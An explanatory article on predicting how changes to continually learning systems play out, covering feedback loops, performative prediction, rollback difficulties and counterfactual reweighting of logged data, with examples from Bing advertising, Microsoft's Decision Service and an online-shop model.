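# Predicting the effects of changes to systems that keep learning

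## What changes, and what has to be predicted

A continually learning system is software that keeps updating itself from data it gathers while people use it. Ride-hailing dispatch, recommendation feeds and some code-completion tools work this way. With most machine-learning products, engineers instead train a model, freeze it, put it into service and replace it when its performance has slipped. They can test a change to a frozen model on stored examples and expect similar behaviour in service. When a system keeps learning, a change also affects the data it gathers next, and those data change the system further. Engineers therefore have to predict how the system will behave after more learning, though they can only inspect how it behaves just after the change.

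### The learning loop

At any moment the system has a state. This may be the weights of a neural network (the numbers that fix how it turns inputs into outputs), a table of estimates, or a file of notes. The learning algorithm combines the current state with the latest data and produces a new state. The new state acts: it ranks the videos, picks the driver, completes the line of code. People respond to what it did, and their responses are the next data. In shorthand:

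new state = U(current state, data)

next data = W(new state, everything else going on in the world)

U is the update rule, which the designers choose. W is the world's response, which they do not choose and mostly do not know. The feedback loop runs through U and W.

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that many more deployed systems should learn like this, and one of its examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021 Lyft deployed an algorithm for matching drivers with riders that uses reinforcement learning (learning from a numerical reward rather than from correct answers) to revise its estimates from the outcomes of its matches. Each match moves a driver, which changes where the free cars are and therefore which matches are available a few minutes later. The algorithm learns from those matches too. Demand also shifts with the season or when there is a concert, but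 the algorithm doesn't cause those shifts.

In *Monitoring AI systems*, Onnes (2022) gives a quick test for a learning system, which is whether the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. The test is broad enough to include a model that engineers replace once a year. Prediction becomes difficult when a system learns while running, which Onnes represents with an extra arrow from the output back into training. Because of this feedback, nobody can check the model once and then treat it as a fixed part.

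The feedback loop runs through different parts of different systems, and at different speeds. Lyft's algorithm updates numerical estimates from real-time feedback. An assistant built on a language model may instead write notes that it reads in the next session, which changes its behaviour without changing its weights. Behdin and colleagues accept that learning from text could in principle count as continual learning, but leave open whether a finite stretch of text can hold enough information. Most providers of large language models train on fixed datasets and release a new model every few months, though a few products now update from live use. If the data for the next release include the effects of the last one, the loop still exists, but it is slower and people are part of it. These differences affect what a forecaster can do. A person can read and delete a stored note, but not a small shift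 across millions of weights, and a release at least provides a date on which to run tests.

### Ordinary updates and structural changes

An ordinary learning update changes a system's state without changing the rule for updating it. For example, a dispatch algorithm might lower its estimate of the value of a car at the airport on a Tuesday evening because the last few cars there waited an hour. A structural change alters how the system learns or decides. Engineers make one if they change the algorithm's reward so that it scores a match by completed rides minus the rider's waiting time. Changes to a network's architecture, inputs, update rule or memory design are also structural. Just after a structural change, every stored estimate may be the same as before, and only the direction in which the estimates will move is different.

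Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define continual learning formally in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They take a set of possible behaviours, for instance one for each setting of the weights in a network of a given size, and define a learning rule as a function that picks a member of the set after each new experience. Learning is a search through this set, and a continual learner never settles permanently on one member. In these terms, an ordinary update moves the system to another member under the same rule, while a structural change replaces the rule or the set.

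Changing a small setting can alter a system's long-run behaviour, even if nobody edits its parameters directly. Behdin and colleagues describe a toy network with 64 parameters, trained by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. If the size of the adjustments shrinks to zero over time, the network settles permanently on one set of parameters. If the designers instead let the system learn the size of the adjustments, its parameters never stop changing.

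Whether a change counts as structural or as continued learning depends partly on how the system is described. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent, there are infinitely many sets it could be said to search. If the set contains only weights, a system that rewrites its own learning rule has made a structural change, but if the set also contains learning rules, the system has only continued learning. For forecasting, it makes sense to count a change as structural if it alters anything the designers held constant when they last tested the system, because their evidence doesn't cover such changes.

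### Direct and total effect

The direct effect of a change is the difference it makes while the data and everything already learned stay fixed. The total effect is the difference it makes once the system has also learned from the data that the changed version produces. The two effects can differ greatly.

An online shop predicts next week's orders for a product. The higher the prediction, the more room the product gets on the page. Ten orders a week come in whatever the prediction, and each predicted order brings in e more because of the extra room. Every week the shop retrains by setting the prediction to the orders it has just received, which equal 10 + e times the last prediction. With e = 0.5, the prediction settles at 20, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The designers then make predictions affect the layout more, which raises e to 0.8. The stored prediction is still 20, so the next retraining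 raises it to 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26. This rise of 6 is the direct effect of the redesign. The shop then uses the new prediction to lay out the page, and the following week brings 10 + 0.8 × 26 = 30.8 orders.

| Retrainings since the change | Prediction | Rise over 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 26 | 6 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 40.2 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 46.8 | 26.8 |
| in the long run | 50 | 30 |

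The prediction stops rising at 50, where 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. The total rise is 30, five times the rise in the first reading. In general, the loop multiplies the direct effect by 1/(1 − e), where e is the new value, and this factor grows quickly as e nears 1. At e = 0.9 the resting point is 100. At e = 1 there is no resting point, and the prediction climbs by 10 every week for as long as the model holds. The loop also magnifies small errors in measuring e. If the true value after the change is 0.85 rather than 0.8, the first reading is 27 instead of 26, a difference that ordinary weekly noise would hide, but the resting point is about 67 instead of 50.

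*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict, and the arithmetic is a simple case of this. In the paper's opening example, a bank judges an applicant risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper defines a model as stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, as happens at 50 in the shop, and proves that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions.

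Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey of the field, write the split between the two effects as an equation. Let φ be the model now in service, θ the candidate to replace it, D(φ) and D(θ) the data that each produces when deployed, and Risk(θ, D) the average error of θ on data D. Then the error of the candidate once it is in service is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

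Engineers can estimate the term before the bracket from data they already have. The bracket holds the contribution of the shifted data, which do not exist until somebody deploys θ. The equation is true by construction, but it shows that a model can reach a low error in two ways. It can fit people as they are, or it can change them so that they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second way steering.

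In a toy model from Perdomo and colleagues, outcomes follow a natural pattern of strength μ, and each prediction pushes them further in the predicted direction with strength ε. When both are 0.2, the best model would have strength μ, or 0.2, if predictions didn't affect outcomes. Retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε), which is 0.25. The model with the lowest error after deployment has strength μ/(1 − 2ε), about 0.33, because exaggerated predictions make the outcomes more lopsided and so easier to predict. You couldn't tell from the data collected at 0.25 that this stronger model would have lower error.

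Retraining sometimes finds the best model. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) gives a simple regression problem in which this happens if only the average of the data responds to the model. When the spread responds too, the excess error is the lowest achievable error times σ²/(1 − μ)², where μ here is the response of the average and σ is the response of the spread. If μ is 0.8 and σ is only 0.2, retraining settles on a model with twice the lowest achievable error.

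The survey's equation covers a single deployment, and the basic form of the theory assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when it is deployed. The total effect also includes the effects of every later retraining and the reactions of users who remember earlier versions.

### Why the total effect is hard to forecast

Real systems are harder to predict than the shop, which has one number to learn and one known response. The first difficulty arises within the model. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) call it entanglement in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, which draws on experience of running such systems at Google. A model that uses many input signals learns a weight for each that depends on all the others, so if one signal changes its range, the best weights for the rest change too. Adding or dropping an input, altering a learning setting, or changing how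 the system samples its data has the same effect. They call this rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Because of entanglement, correcting one part of a system can make the whole perform worse. Suppose an input runs ten per cent too high and the model downstream has learned to discount it. If another team corrects the input, the model's forecasts will be too low until it has relearned. Sculley and colleagues describe corrections of this kind. They also warn that when a system combines several models, making one more accurate can make the whole less accurate if its remaining errors coincide more often with the other models' errors. Testing that model by itself would show only the improvement.

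The data then change in response, and designers may not know even in which direction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast a video recommendation, which can bring about the click it predicts, with a forecast of light traffic, which sends drivers onto the road and makes itself wrong. In the shop's formula, a self-defeating prediction makes e negative. At e = −0.5, the loop shrinks a direct effect to two thirds of its size, whereas e = 0.8 multiplied it by five. A change to one system can also affect the data another system learns from. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page on which one model picks the products and another picks the reviews. Improving either model changes how visitors click on both products and reviews, so the untouched model starts to learn something new. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the resulting routine, in which engineers fit the model, deployment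 shifts the data, and engineers fit the model again, with the model in service always out of date.

The order of past data matters as well. Suppose a system starts with an estimate of 0 and moves it halfway towards each new observation. If the observations are 10 and then 20, it ends at 12.5. In the reverse order, it ends at 10. Later data gradually shrink this difference, but *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) explains that a neural network may keep such a difference because its error surface has many valleys, and an early step can determine which one training descends into. Optimizers, the routines that compute each training step, also keep running averages of earlier steps. If an average retains a fraction β of itself at every step, the influence of a given step halves after log(0.5)/log(β) steps, which is about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and about 690 for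 β = 0.999. Two copies with identical weights can therefore diverge even on identical data if their running averages differ.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports a small test of whether the effects of early training persist when two networks end up behaving alike. The test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The networks in each of 20 pairs had different early training, then trained for a long time towards the same objective. In 16 pairs, the behaviour matched by a criterion fixed beforehand. The matched networks still disagreed on about 3.1 per cent of predictions, and their internal representations still showed measurable effects of the earlier training. Passing the same test is therefore weak evidence that two systems are the same, and systems that differ inside may respond differently to the next change. The finding does not show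 that hidden history is dangerous, because the networks were tiny, the task was easy, and fresh classifiers trained on the internal representations recovered practically the same information from both histories.

Delay makes all of this worse. In the shop, the prediction has moved less than half the distance to its final value after three retrainings, and it needs eleven to move nine tenths of the way. That takes eleven weeks with weekly retraining and eleven months with monthly retraining, and the designers will have changed other things in the meantime. Sculley and colleagues observe that feedback loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, as they may when models are updated infrequently. A slow loop can easily be mistaken for a trend with some other cause.

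### Popper's argument and its limit

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the course of human history is impossible to predict in principle. He was arguing against the belief, which he found in Marxism among other doctrines, that a science of society could foretell the stages through which history must pass. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by naimisha_forest, sets out his argument in three steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends on the second step, for which Popper's reason is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full today would have made it already. Popper did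 not regard this remark as a proof, but he separately offered a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

The argument carries over fairly directly to a continually learning system. The system's behavior next year depends on what it will have learned by then, and a complete forecast of that would mean having learned it now. The argument is strongest for a system that tries to predict the results of modifying itself, since Popper's proof concerns a predictor's own results. Designers are outside the system, so it is logically possible for them to run a copy ahead of the original. In practice they can't, because the copy would need next year's data, which will come from people who have not yet encountered the changed version.

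Popper held that his conclusion excludes prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events. He considered it fully compatible with conditional predictions, which say that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Forecasts of a learning system can be of that kind. Suppose the shop knows only that e lies between 0.75 and 0.85. It cannot say exactly how many orders it will get next month, but it can say that the prediction will settle between 40 and 67 rather than grow without limit. Or suppose that e is exactly 0.8 and that chance moves each week's orders up or down with a standard deviation of 3. Nobody can know the weekly figures in advance, but in the long run they will average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Neither the bound nor the statistical forecast specifies the future data, but either may be enough to decide whether a change is safe.

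Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount an earlier version of this dispute among economists. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes what people do and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true after publication, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. On a plot of outcome against forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome agree. Finding that point requires knowing the curve, which is W, the response that designers mostly have to learn by deploying something.

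### Tests, staged rollout and rollback

Engineers deploy changes cautiously and watch the results. In an A/B test, they assign users at random to the old or new version and compare the results over the same period. Holidays, news and other events that would distort a comparison of this month with last month then affect both groups about equally. In a staged rollout, engineers release the change to a growing share of use and check the results before each increase. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's guidance on running large services, calls the early stage a canary. In its example, a faulty release that fails 20 per cent of its requests but receives only 5 per cent of the traffic causes 1 per cent of the service's requests to fail. If the canary looks much worse than the rest, the engineers return to the earlier version, which is called a rollback.

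These methods catch faults that appear at once. Feedback loops are harder to catch, partly because their effects take time to appear. Google advises running a canary long enough to be representative, but notes that a team releasing daily cannot run one for a week. Even a one-week test in the shop would accurately show a rise of about 6 for that week but miss any later change.

The share of customers included at each stage of a release also affects the result. Suppose the shop shows the new page to some of its customers, while a single prediction, learned from everybody's orders, serves them all. At a share of 5 per cent, the average e is 0.515 and the prediction settles at 20.6. It settles at 28.6 when half of customers see the page, and at 50 when all of them do. A team that waited for the prediction to settle at the halfway stage would have seen a rise of 8.6 out of an eventual 30, and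 might well have expected only about as much again from the full release. Before its worldwide release, Lyft used a switchback experiment, in which the whole service alternates between the two policies. This design suits a market where two groups of riders tested at the same time would share the same drivers.

Rolling back a change can be difficult even in ordinary software. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a release that starts compressing the data it saves. Once it has saved some, engineers can't go back to the old version, because that version can't decompress the data. Amazon avoids this by splitting the change into two releases. The first lets every server read the new format while all of them still write the old one. The second, usually a few days later, starts writing the new format. Engineers on DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, warn that the state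 after a rollback may differ from the state before the change, so they deliberately roll back in testing before every deployment (quoted in Willison, 2022).

In a learning system, the old code can still read the leftover data, and it learns from them. Suppose the shop restores the old page five weeks after the redesign, when the prediction is 40.2. The next retraining gives 10 + 0.5 × 40.2, about 30, where the old system would have given 20. The prediction takes five weeks on the old code to come within one order of 20. The shop could have avoided this by also restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of what the system had learned at an earlier time. For a neural network, the checkpoint has to include more than the weights. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis list the optimizer's running averages, the position in the data order and any external memory as parts of the state that determines the next update.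 Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy ready, but they also advise teams to treat checkpoints as evolving rather than as versioned artefacts. A team that took this to mean it need not archive checkpoints would have no complete copy to restore.

Even a complete checkpoint restores only the machine. The orders logged during those five weeks are still in the database, and the next retraining will use them unless someone excludes them. Customers may also have formed habits during their five weeks with the new page. In the formalism that Behdin and colleagues use, an agent can never pass an earlier history back into its environment, so the restored system will serve people who have already used the version it replaces.

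## Bing's advertising system: estimating a change from past data

Rolling back a change cannot undo all its effects, so engineers would like to predict them before any user sees the new version. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) tried to do this for the system that places advertisements on the results pages of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, using data the system had already logged. They estimated how it would have performed during the weeks of data collection if it had been running a different version. This estimate is counterfactual because nobody ran the other version in those weeks.

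### The auction and its loops

Advertisers bid on search terms, and each bid is the most the advertiser will pay for a click. When somebody searches, Bing holds an auction among the matching ads. A statistical model estimates the probability that the user will click each ad in each position, and the system multiplies this by the bid to get a score. An ad with a bid of $2 and a click probability of 3 per cent scores 6 cents. The highest-scoring ads go in the mainline, the prominent part of the page, if they reach a minimum score called the reserve. Others go in the sidebar, where fewer people notice them. An advertiser pays only when a user clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have won the same position.

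This system has several feedback loops. Users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them or move to another search engine. Advertisers compare what their clicks cost with what they earn, and change their bids. The click model learns from the pages the system chose to show, so a new ranking also changes the model's later training data. Bing serves thousands of pages a second, and each one alters a user's goodwill very slightly. The accumulated effect becomes measurable only after a few weeks.

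A live experiment on such a system typically takes a couple of months, and the team must build the whole change before starting. The team can easily split users at random, but it probably can't split advertisers at the same time, because each auction involves several of them. The versions under test may also learn from each other's data. Bottou and colleagues wanted a method that took less time and work for the design stage, when engineers have many ideas, most of them not worth a two-month test.

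### How raw logs mislead

One such idea was to give the click model information about the top ad when it estimated the click probability of the second mainline ad. The existing model didn't use this information. To see whether the top ad mattered, Bottou and colleagues took three hours of Bing logs and kept the pages with at least two mainline ads. They drew 2,000 pages on which the model had estimated the top ad's click probability at below 0.15, and 2,000 on which the estimate was 0.15 or more. The table shows how often users clicked the second ad.

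| Top ad's estimated click probability | All pages | Second ad's own estimate low | Second ad's own estimate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 0.15 or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, users clicked the second ad more often when it sat below a strong one, but when the pages are split by the second ad's own estimate, they clicked it less often below a strong ad in both columns. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises because the second ad's estimate was high on 25 per cent of the pages in the lower row but on only 9 per cent in the upper row. If the lower row had the same mix of pages as the upper one, its overall click rate would be about 5.7 per cent instead of 7.5. The two estimates probably rise together because somebody who wants to buy something is more ready to click ads in any position.

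Splitting the pages removes one common cause, but others may remain. The samples are also small enough that chance could plausibly explain the difference between the two rows in any column.

But if the split figures are right, the new input would make the click model more accurate, and the model would lower its estimates for second ads on commercial searches. Some of those ads would miss the reserve and drop to the sidebar. Bottou and colleagues expect that the better model would probably lose clicks and money because the reserve was tuned to the old model's errors. This is the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described. Engineers could retune the reserve, but the table doesn't show where the system would end up.

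### Reweighting the logs

Randomisation removes the problem of hidden causes. If chance decides which page a user sees, no trait of the user can explain why one page gets more clicks. Random choices also let engineers estimate the results of making the same choices in different proportions.

Suppose a system chose at random between two page layouts, showing A on 90 per cent of pages and B on 10 per cent. In 1,000 pages, A appeared 900 times and got 45 clicks, a rate of 5 per cent. B appeared 100 times and got 8 clicks, a rate of 8 per cent. If the system had instead shown each layout half the time, each would have appeared on about 500 pages. Each logged A page therefore gets a weight of 500/900, and each B page gets a weight of 500/100. The weighted clicks total 45 × 500/900 + 8 × 500/100 = 65, so the estimated click rate is 6.5 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent in the logged data.

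The general version works in the same way. Let ω stand for everything about one page view (the user, the query, the scores, the layout and the clicks) and let y(ω) be the number of clicks. Let P(ω) be the probability of that page view under the system that ran, and P\*(ω) its probability under the proposal. The average number of clicks under the proposal is

Y\* = Σ y(ω) P\*(ω).

Multiplying and dividing by P(ω) gives

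Y\* = Σ y(ω) × [P\*(ω)/P(ω)] × P(ω).

This is an average over pages as the actual system produced them, except that each page's clicks are multiplied by a weight w = P\*(ω)/P(ω). The log is a sample of exactly those pages. With n logged pages, the estimate is therefore

Y\* ≈ (1/n) × (y₁w₁ + y₂w₂ + … + yₙwₙ).

It may seem impossible to compute the weights, because nobody knows the probability that a particular person will search for something or click on an ad. But P(ω) is a product of steps:

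P(ω) = P(user and query) × P(scores, given query and ads) × P(layout, given scores and bids) × P(clicks, given layout and user).

If the proposal changes only the scoring, the other factors are the same in P and P\*, and they cancel:

w = P\*(scores, given query and ads) / P(scores, given query and ads).

The designers wrote both distributions, so they can calculate the ratio. They don't need a model of the users, because the log records what users did.

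The older alternative is replay, in which engineers rerun past auctions with new settings and use a click model to guess what users would have done. Its estimates are only as accurate as the click model, so it is poorly suited to tuning a setting meant to compensate for that model's errors. Bottou and colleagues used reweighting for one such setting. Engineers can also combine the two methods by predicting the result with a click model and using reweighting only to estimate the model's error. If the model predicts 6.2 per cent for the proposal and the reweighted data indicate that this is 0.3 percentage points too low, the combined estimate is 6.5 per cent. This estimate is less noisy than one from reweighting alone because the weights multiply small errors instead of whole clicks.

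Reweighting works only if the logged system had some chance of doing whatever the proposed system would do. If it could never have shown B, the weight for B would be 0.5 divided by zero. A system that always picks the highest-scoring layout collects no evidence about the others, however many pages it logs. So engineers have to randomise choices before they know exactly which questions they will ask, and record the probability of each choice.

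### Clipped weights and the two intervals

Large weights make an estimate noisy. In the example, one more click on layout B would raise the estimate of 6.5 per cent by half a percentage point, and the estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the system had shown B on only one page in a thousand, each of those pages would count 500 times.

Bottou and colleagues handle this by choosing a limit R and giving a weight of zero to every page whose weight reaches it. They call the resulting weights clipped weights. They set R to the fifth largest weight in the data. Dropping pages biases the estimate downwards, by an amount they can bound. Before clipping, the weights average 1 apart from sampling error. If they average 0.97 afterwards, the dropped pages represent 3 per cent of the traffic under the proposal. If a page can get at most M clicks, that missing traffic contributes between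 0 and 0.03 × M clicks per page. This range is the inner confidence interval. The outer interval covers the sampling error in the remaining traffic.

With a limit of 4 in the example, all the B pages drop out, leaving 25 clicks per 1,000 pages and an average weight of 0.5. If a page can get at most one click, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5 to 52.5 per cent, even before sampling error. Logging another million pages with the same 90/10 split and the same limit would not narrow that range. Showing B on 20 per cent of pages would narrow it, because B's weight would fall to 2.5 and its pages would count again. The team should therefore change what it randomises if the inner interval is wide, and go on collecting data as before if the outer interval is wide.

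The distinction matters most when a program searches for the best setting automatically, because the setting with the highest estimate may well be one that the log barely covers. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the clipped estimate, which assigns zero value to the missing traffic.

### The reserve-price experiment

In a real test, Bottou and colleagues asked what would have happened if Bing had raised or lowered all its mainline reserves by a given percentage. They modified the system to draw a random multiplier for each page and apply it to the reserves. The multipliers averaged 1, and 95 per cent lay between 0.52 and 1.74. Over five weeks they collected data on 22 million result pages.

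From this one log they estimated three quantities for a range of reserve changes: mainline ads per page, clicks per page and revenue per page. To estimate the effect of an 18 per cent cut, for instance, a page that drew a multiplier of 0.6 gets a weight of about 2.2, and a page that drew 1.4 gets about 0.35. These weights are mild, but for a cut of one half, a page that drew 0.4 would get a weight of nearly 60. There are few such pages, so the inner intervals widened sharply outside the range covered by the random multipliers. Revenue was noisier than clicks because advertisers pay high prices on a few very competitive searches.

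They then checked the estimates against a second, equally large group of pages served over the same weeks, on which Bing actually cut the reserves by about 18 per cent. The measured values closely matched the estimates for all three quantities. They used a third group, served without randomisation, to measure the effects of randomising. Randomising slightly increased the number of mainline ads, and its effects on clicks and revenue were too small to distinguish from chance.

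The researchers later widened the usable range without collecting more data. Many different multipliers lead to the same page, and users see only the page. If any multiplier from 0.8 to 1.1 would have produced the page a user saw, the researchers can calculate the weight from the probabilities of that whole range under the old and new settings, rather than those of the exact number drawn. Those ratios are less extreme, so fewer pages hit the limit. Revenue needs an extra step, because the price of a click also depends on scores that users never see.

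This is good evidence that reweighting works for the question it was applied to, but it was a fairly easy test. An 18 per cent cut lies well inside the range of the random multipliers. Bing also assigned each page view to a group separately, regardless of the user. The same person could see a page with normal reserves and then one with reduced reserves, so users had no chance to develop different habits under the two settings.

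### Assuming that nobody reacts

Bottou and colleagues assigned pages this way deliberately, because they wanted to estimate how the system would have performed with different reserves if neither users nor advertisers had reacted. They call this condition the isolation assumption, after the isolated systems of physics. Under it, each page is a separate trial whose outcome does not affect the next. Reweighting therefore estimates only the direct effect of a change and leaves out the rest of the total effect, including whatever the click model would have learned from the new pages.

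They write that the assumption should "remain under constant scrutiny", and they suggest tracking other measures alongside revenue. Human judges can rate how relevant the ads are, and the team can use the auctions to estimate how much value advertisers keep after paying. When the team tuned its auction settings on 12 million pages, it maximised the estimated value of clicks to advertisers, which is less likely to increase merely because prices rise. It also limited the average number of mainline ads so that users wouldn't see too many. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on a guess about what will keep people content rather than a measurement of the long-run effect.

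The assumption can also fail within a day. *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables* (2025) considers advertisers with fixed budgets, whose campaigns pause when the money runs out. If a new rule makes one advertiser spend faster, its campaign pauses sooner. Rivals then win later auctions at different prices, which changes how fast they spend their own budgets. The effects of a change to one campaign can therefore spread across the platform even if nobody decides to react.

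### Small changes at equilibrium

Bottou and colleagues propose a second method, adapted from physics, to account for advertisers' reactions. They assume the operator changes a setting so slowly that everyone is always fully adjusted to it. They then ask how a very small change to the setting would have moved the point at which everyone settles.

The operator first has to estimate what a click is worth to each advertiser. Suppose that a slightly higher bid would bring an advertiser 10 more clicks and cost $20 more in total. If the advertiser has settled on its current bid, a click must be worth about $2 to it, since at $3 it would already have bid more. Finding these figures requires random variation in the bids, but the operator cannot change the bids themselves because advertisers expect to pay according to what they entered. However, ads are ranked by a score equal to the bid times a click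 probability, so multiplying either one by the same factor has the same effect on the ranking. The operator can therefore multiply the click probabilities by random factors, use the results to set prices, and analyse the data as though the bids had varied.

The next step is to work out how each advertiser's best bid shifts when the setting changes a little. Every advertiser's best bid depends on the others' bids, so this means solving a set of linear equations, one for each advertiser. The overall change in clicks or revenue is then

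change in Y = direct change + Σ (change in each advertiser's bid × effect of that bid on Y).

Suppose a 1 per cent rise in reserve prices would increase revenue by 0.4 per cent if bids stayed fixed. Suppose also that advertisers would respond by cutting their bids by 0.5 per cent, and that each 1 per cent cut in bids lowers revenue by 0.6 per cent. The lower bids would then reduce revenue by 0.3 per cent, leaving a net gain of 0.1 per cent.

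The method works only for small changes because it measures a slope at the current resting point. In the previous section's online shop example, the shop's prediction settles at 10/(1 − e), where e is the strength of the loop. At e = 0.5 the slope is 40, so raising e to 0.51 should move the prediction from 20 to 20.4, which is almost exactly right. For the redesign that raised e to 0.8, the same slope gives an estimate of 32, but the prediction actually settles at 50.

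The log also contains nothing about advertisers who never bid but might start, and for advertisers who bid extremely high it gives only a lower limit on what a click is worth to them. Some advertisers may find no profitable bid and leave, or do something else that the equations don't cover. Bottou and colleagues think the same approach could include users, given experiments on how people respond to better or worse ads, but they say this work is not yet complete. They report no live test of the equilibrium method. Neither of their methods can help with behaviour that the system has never tried, such as a new ad format, because the log contains no example to reweight and no slope to measure.

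*Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) suggests how much advertisers' reactions could affect revenue. It studies a platform that makes optimistic starting assumptions about new ads, which raises their scores and therefore the prices that established advertisers pay. Under the most optimistic assumptions considered, revenue was about 9 per cent lower when established advertisers could respond strategically than when they could not. Revenue still rose throughout as the assumptions became more optimistic, so an estimate that ignored these responses would have got the direction of the change right. The 9 per cent figure comes from a model of one market, however, and in the actual data established advertisers did not lower their bids when new ads raised their costs.

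### The Decision Service

The Bing team had to build its randomisation into a particular product. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a general service built at Microsoft that randomises for any product choosing among options. For every decision, it records the situation, the option chosen, the probability of choosing that option and the result. It learns continuously from these records and puts the updated model back into use.

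Its largest deployment chose news stories for the home page of MSN, Microsoft's web portal. It picked a story at random for 33 per cent of decisions and put a new model into service every five minutes. In a two-week A/B test, it raised the click rate in one part of the page by more than 25 per cent compared with the editors' ordering. Visits per user and visit length stayed level or improved. Even with this much randomisation, the weights can be large. With 20 stories to choose from, the least favoured is picked about 1.7 per cent of the time, so each page showing it counts about 60 times in the estimate for a rule that always picks it.

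The service lets engineers estimate the effect of structural changes without deploying them. Using logs from Complex, a media site, Agarwal and colleagues tried a different exploration method, learning rate and set of inputs, and found a combination with a higher estimated click rate. Engineers could also continuously compare a live model's performance with what an earlier model would have achieved on the same traffic, and use the comparison to trigger a rollback. Several customers planned alerts based on this comparison, but none had them in production.

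These estimates depend on accurate records. Agarwal and colleagues took a day of MSN data, introduced faults they had seen in practice, and compared each model's estimated performance in training with its performance on held-out data from the same day. With correct records, the two figures agreed to within 5 per cent.

| Fault in the training records | Factor by which the two figures differed |
|---|---|
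| Reader's browsing history missing for 20% of records | 1.2 |
| Clicks on the two most popular stories arrive early | 1.3 |
| Readers' demographic details present in training but missing in use | 2.4 |
| Editors override 10% of choices, but the old probabilities stay in the log | 3.0 |
| The chosen story is marked as such in the model's inputs | 8.7 |

The estimates also go out of date. A model trained on one day's MSN data and then frozen had 73 per cent of a freshly trained model's click rate on the second day, and 46 per cent on the third. Agarwal and colleagues say that estimates from the log predict future performance only while readers and stories keep the same statistical pattern. Their theory treats each decision as independent of earlier ones. If showing people more celebrity news gradually changed what they wanted to read, the reweighted estimate would not include that change.

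### Estimating long-run effects from logs

In principle, engineers could extend the reweighting method to sequences of decisions by treating a user's whole history as one trial and multiplying the weights of all the decisions in it. But the weights soon become unmanageable. In the two-layout example, a user who saw B on ten visits in a row would have a weight of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, and only about one user in ten billion in the log would have that history.

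Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, avoid this by considering only small changes, as the equilibrium method does. Their system, built at Uber, estimates the long-run effect of late deliveries on customers of its food service. They assume that among orders with the same recorded features, such as size and time of day, it is effectively random which ones arrive late. They add up each customer's activity over a fixed period after an order, then compare the totals for late orders with those for similar punctual ones. Each order needs only the weight for its own delay, so they never have to multiply weights together. This gives the long-run effect of making delays slightly more or less common, provided that the effect of any one delay eventually fades.

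This method captures reactions that page-by-page reweighting leaves out, because customers' changing habits show up in their later orders. It still holds everything else fixed, so it leaves out how the company's own algorithms would relearn. The published evidence is also limited, because Qiu and colleagues cannot release results from Uber's data for confidentiality reasons. They instead test the method on a simulated market built to satisfy their assumption about delays.

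Short experiments are another source of evidence. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) combines early results from a new policy with complete histories collected under an old one. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) uses a short experiment to learn how people move from one state to another, then projects those movements forward. The main difficulty with this method is that the experiment may end before people reach the states the new policy eventually leads to. Two weeks of data from the redesigned shop would cover predictions between 20 and 31, so the forecast for 50 would have to assume that customers behave the same way there.

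Many companies still lack the records that reweighting needs. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain that in large advertising systems like Meta's, where they work, an ad passes through auctions, filters and business rules after the ranking model has scored it. Often nobody logs the probability that the ad will appear, and sometimes that probability isn't well defined. They return to replay with a click model, and train the model to be most accurate on the kinds of ads that the candidate versions would show. They also estimate what share of a candidate's choices has little or no precedent in the log. More data of the same kind will not remove the error from that share, so when it is large they test the candidate in a live A/B test. Their analysis assumes that people respond to a given ad the same way whichever version chose it.

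Other researchers try to improve the log itself. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out which probabilities a system should use while collecting data to minimize the error in later estimates, even if the engineers don't yet know which versions they will compare. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) found that, in tutoring software, estimation methods disagree when a new teaching policy is very different from the logged one. It recommends building deliberate exploration into the logging.

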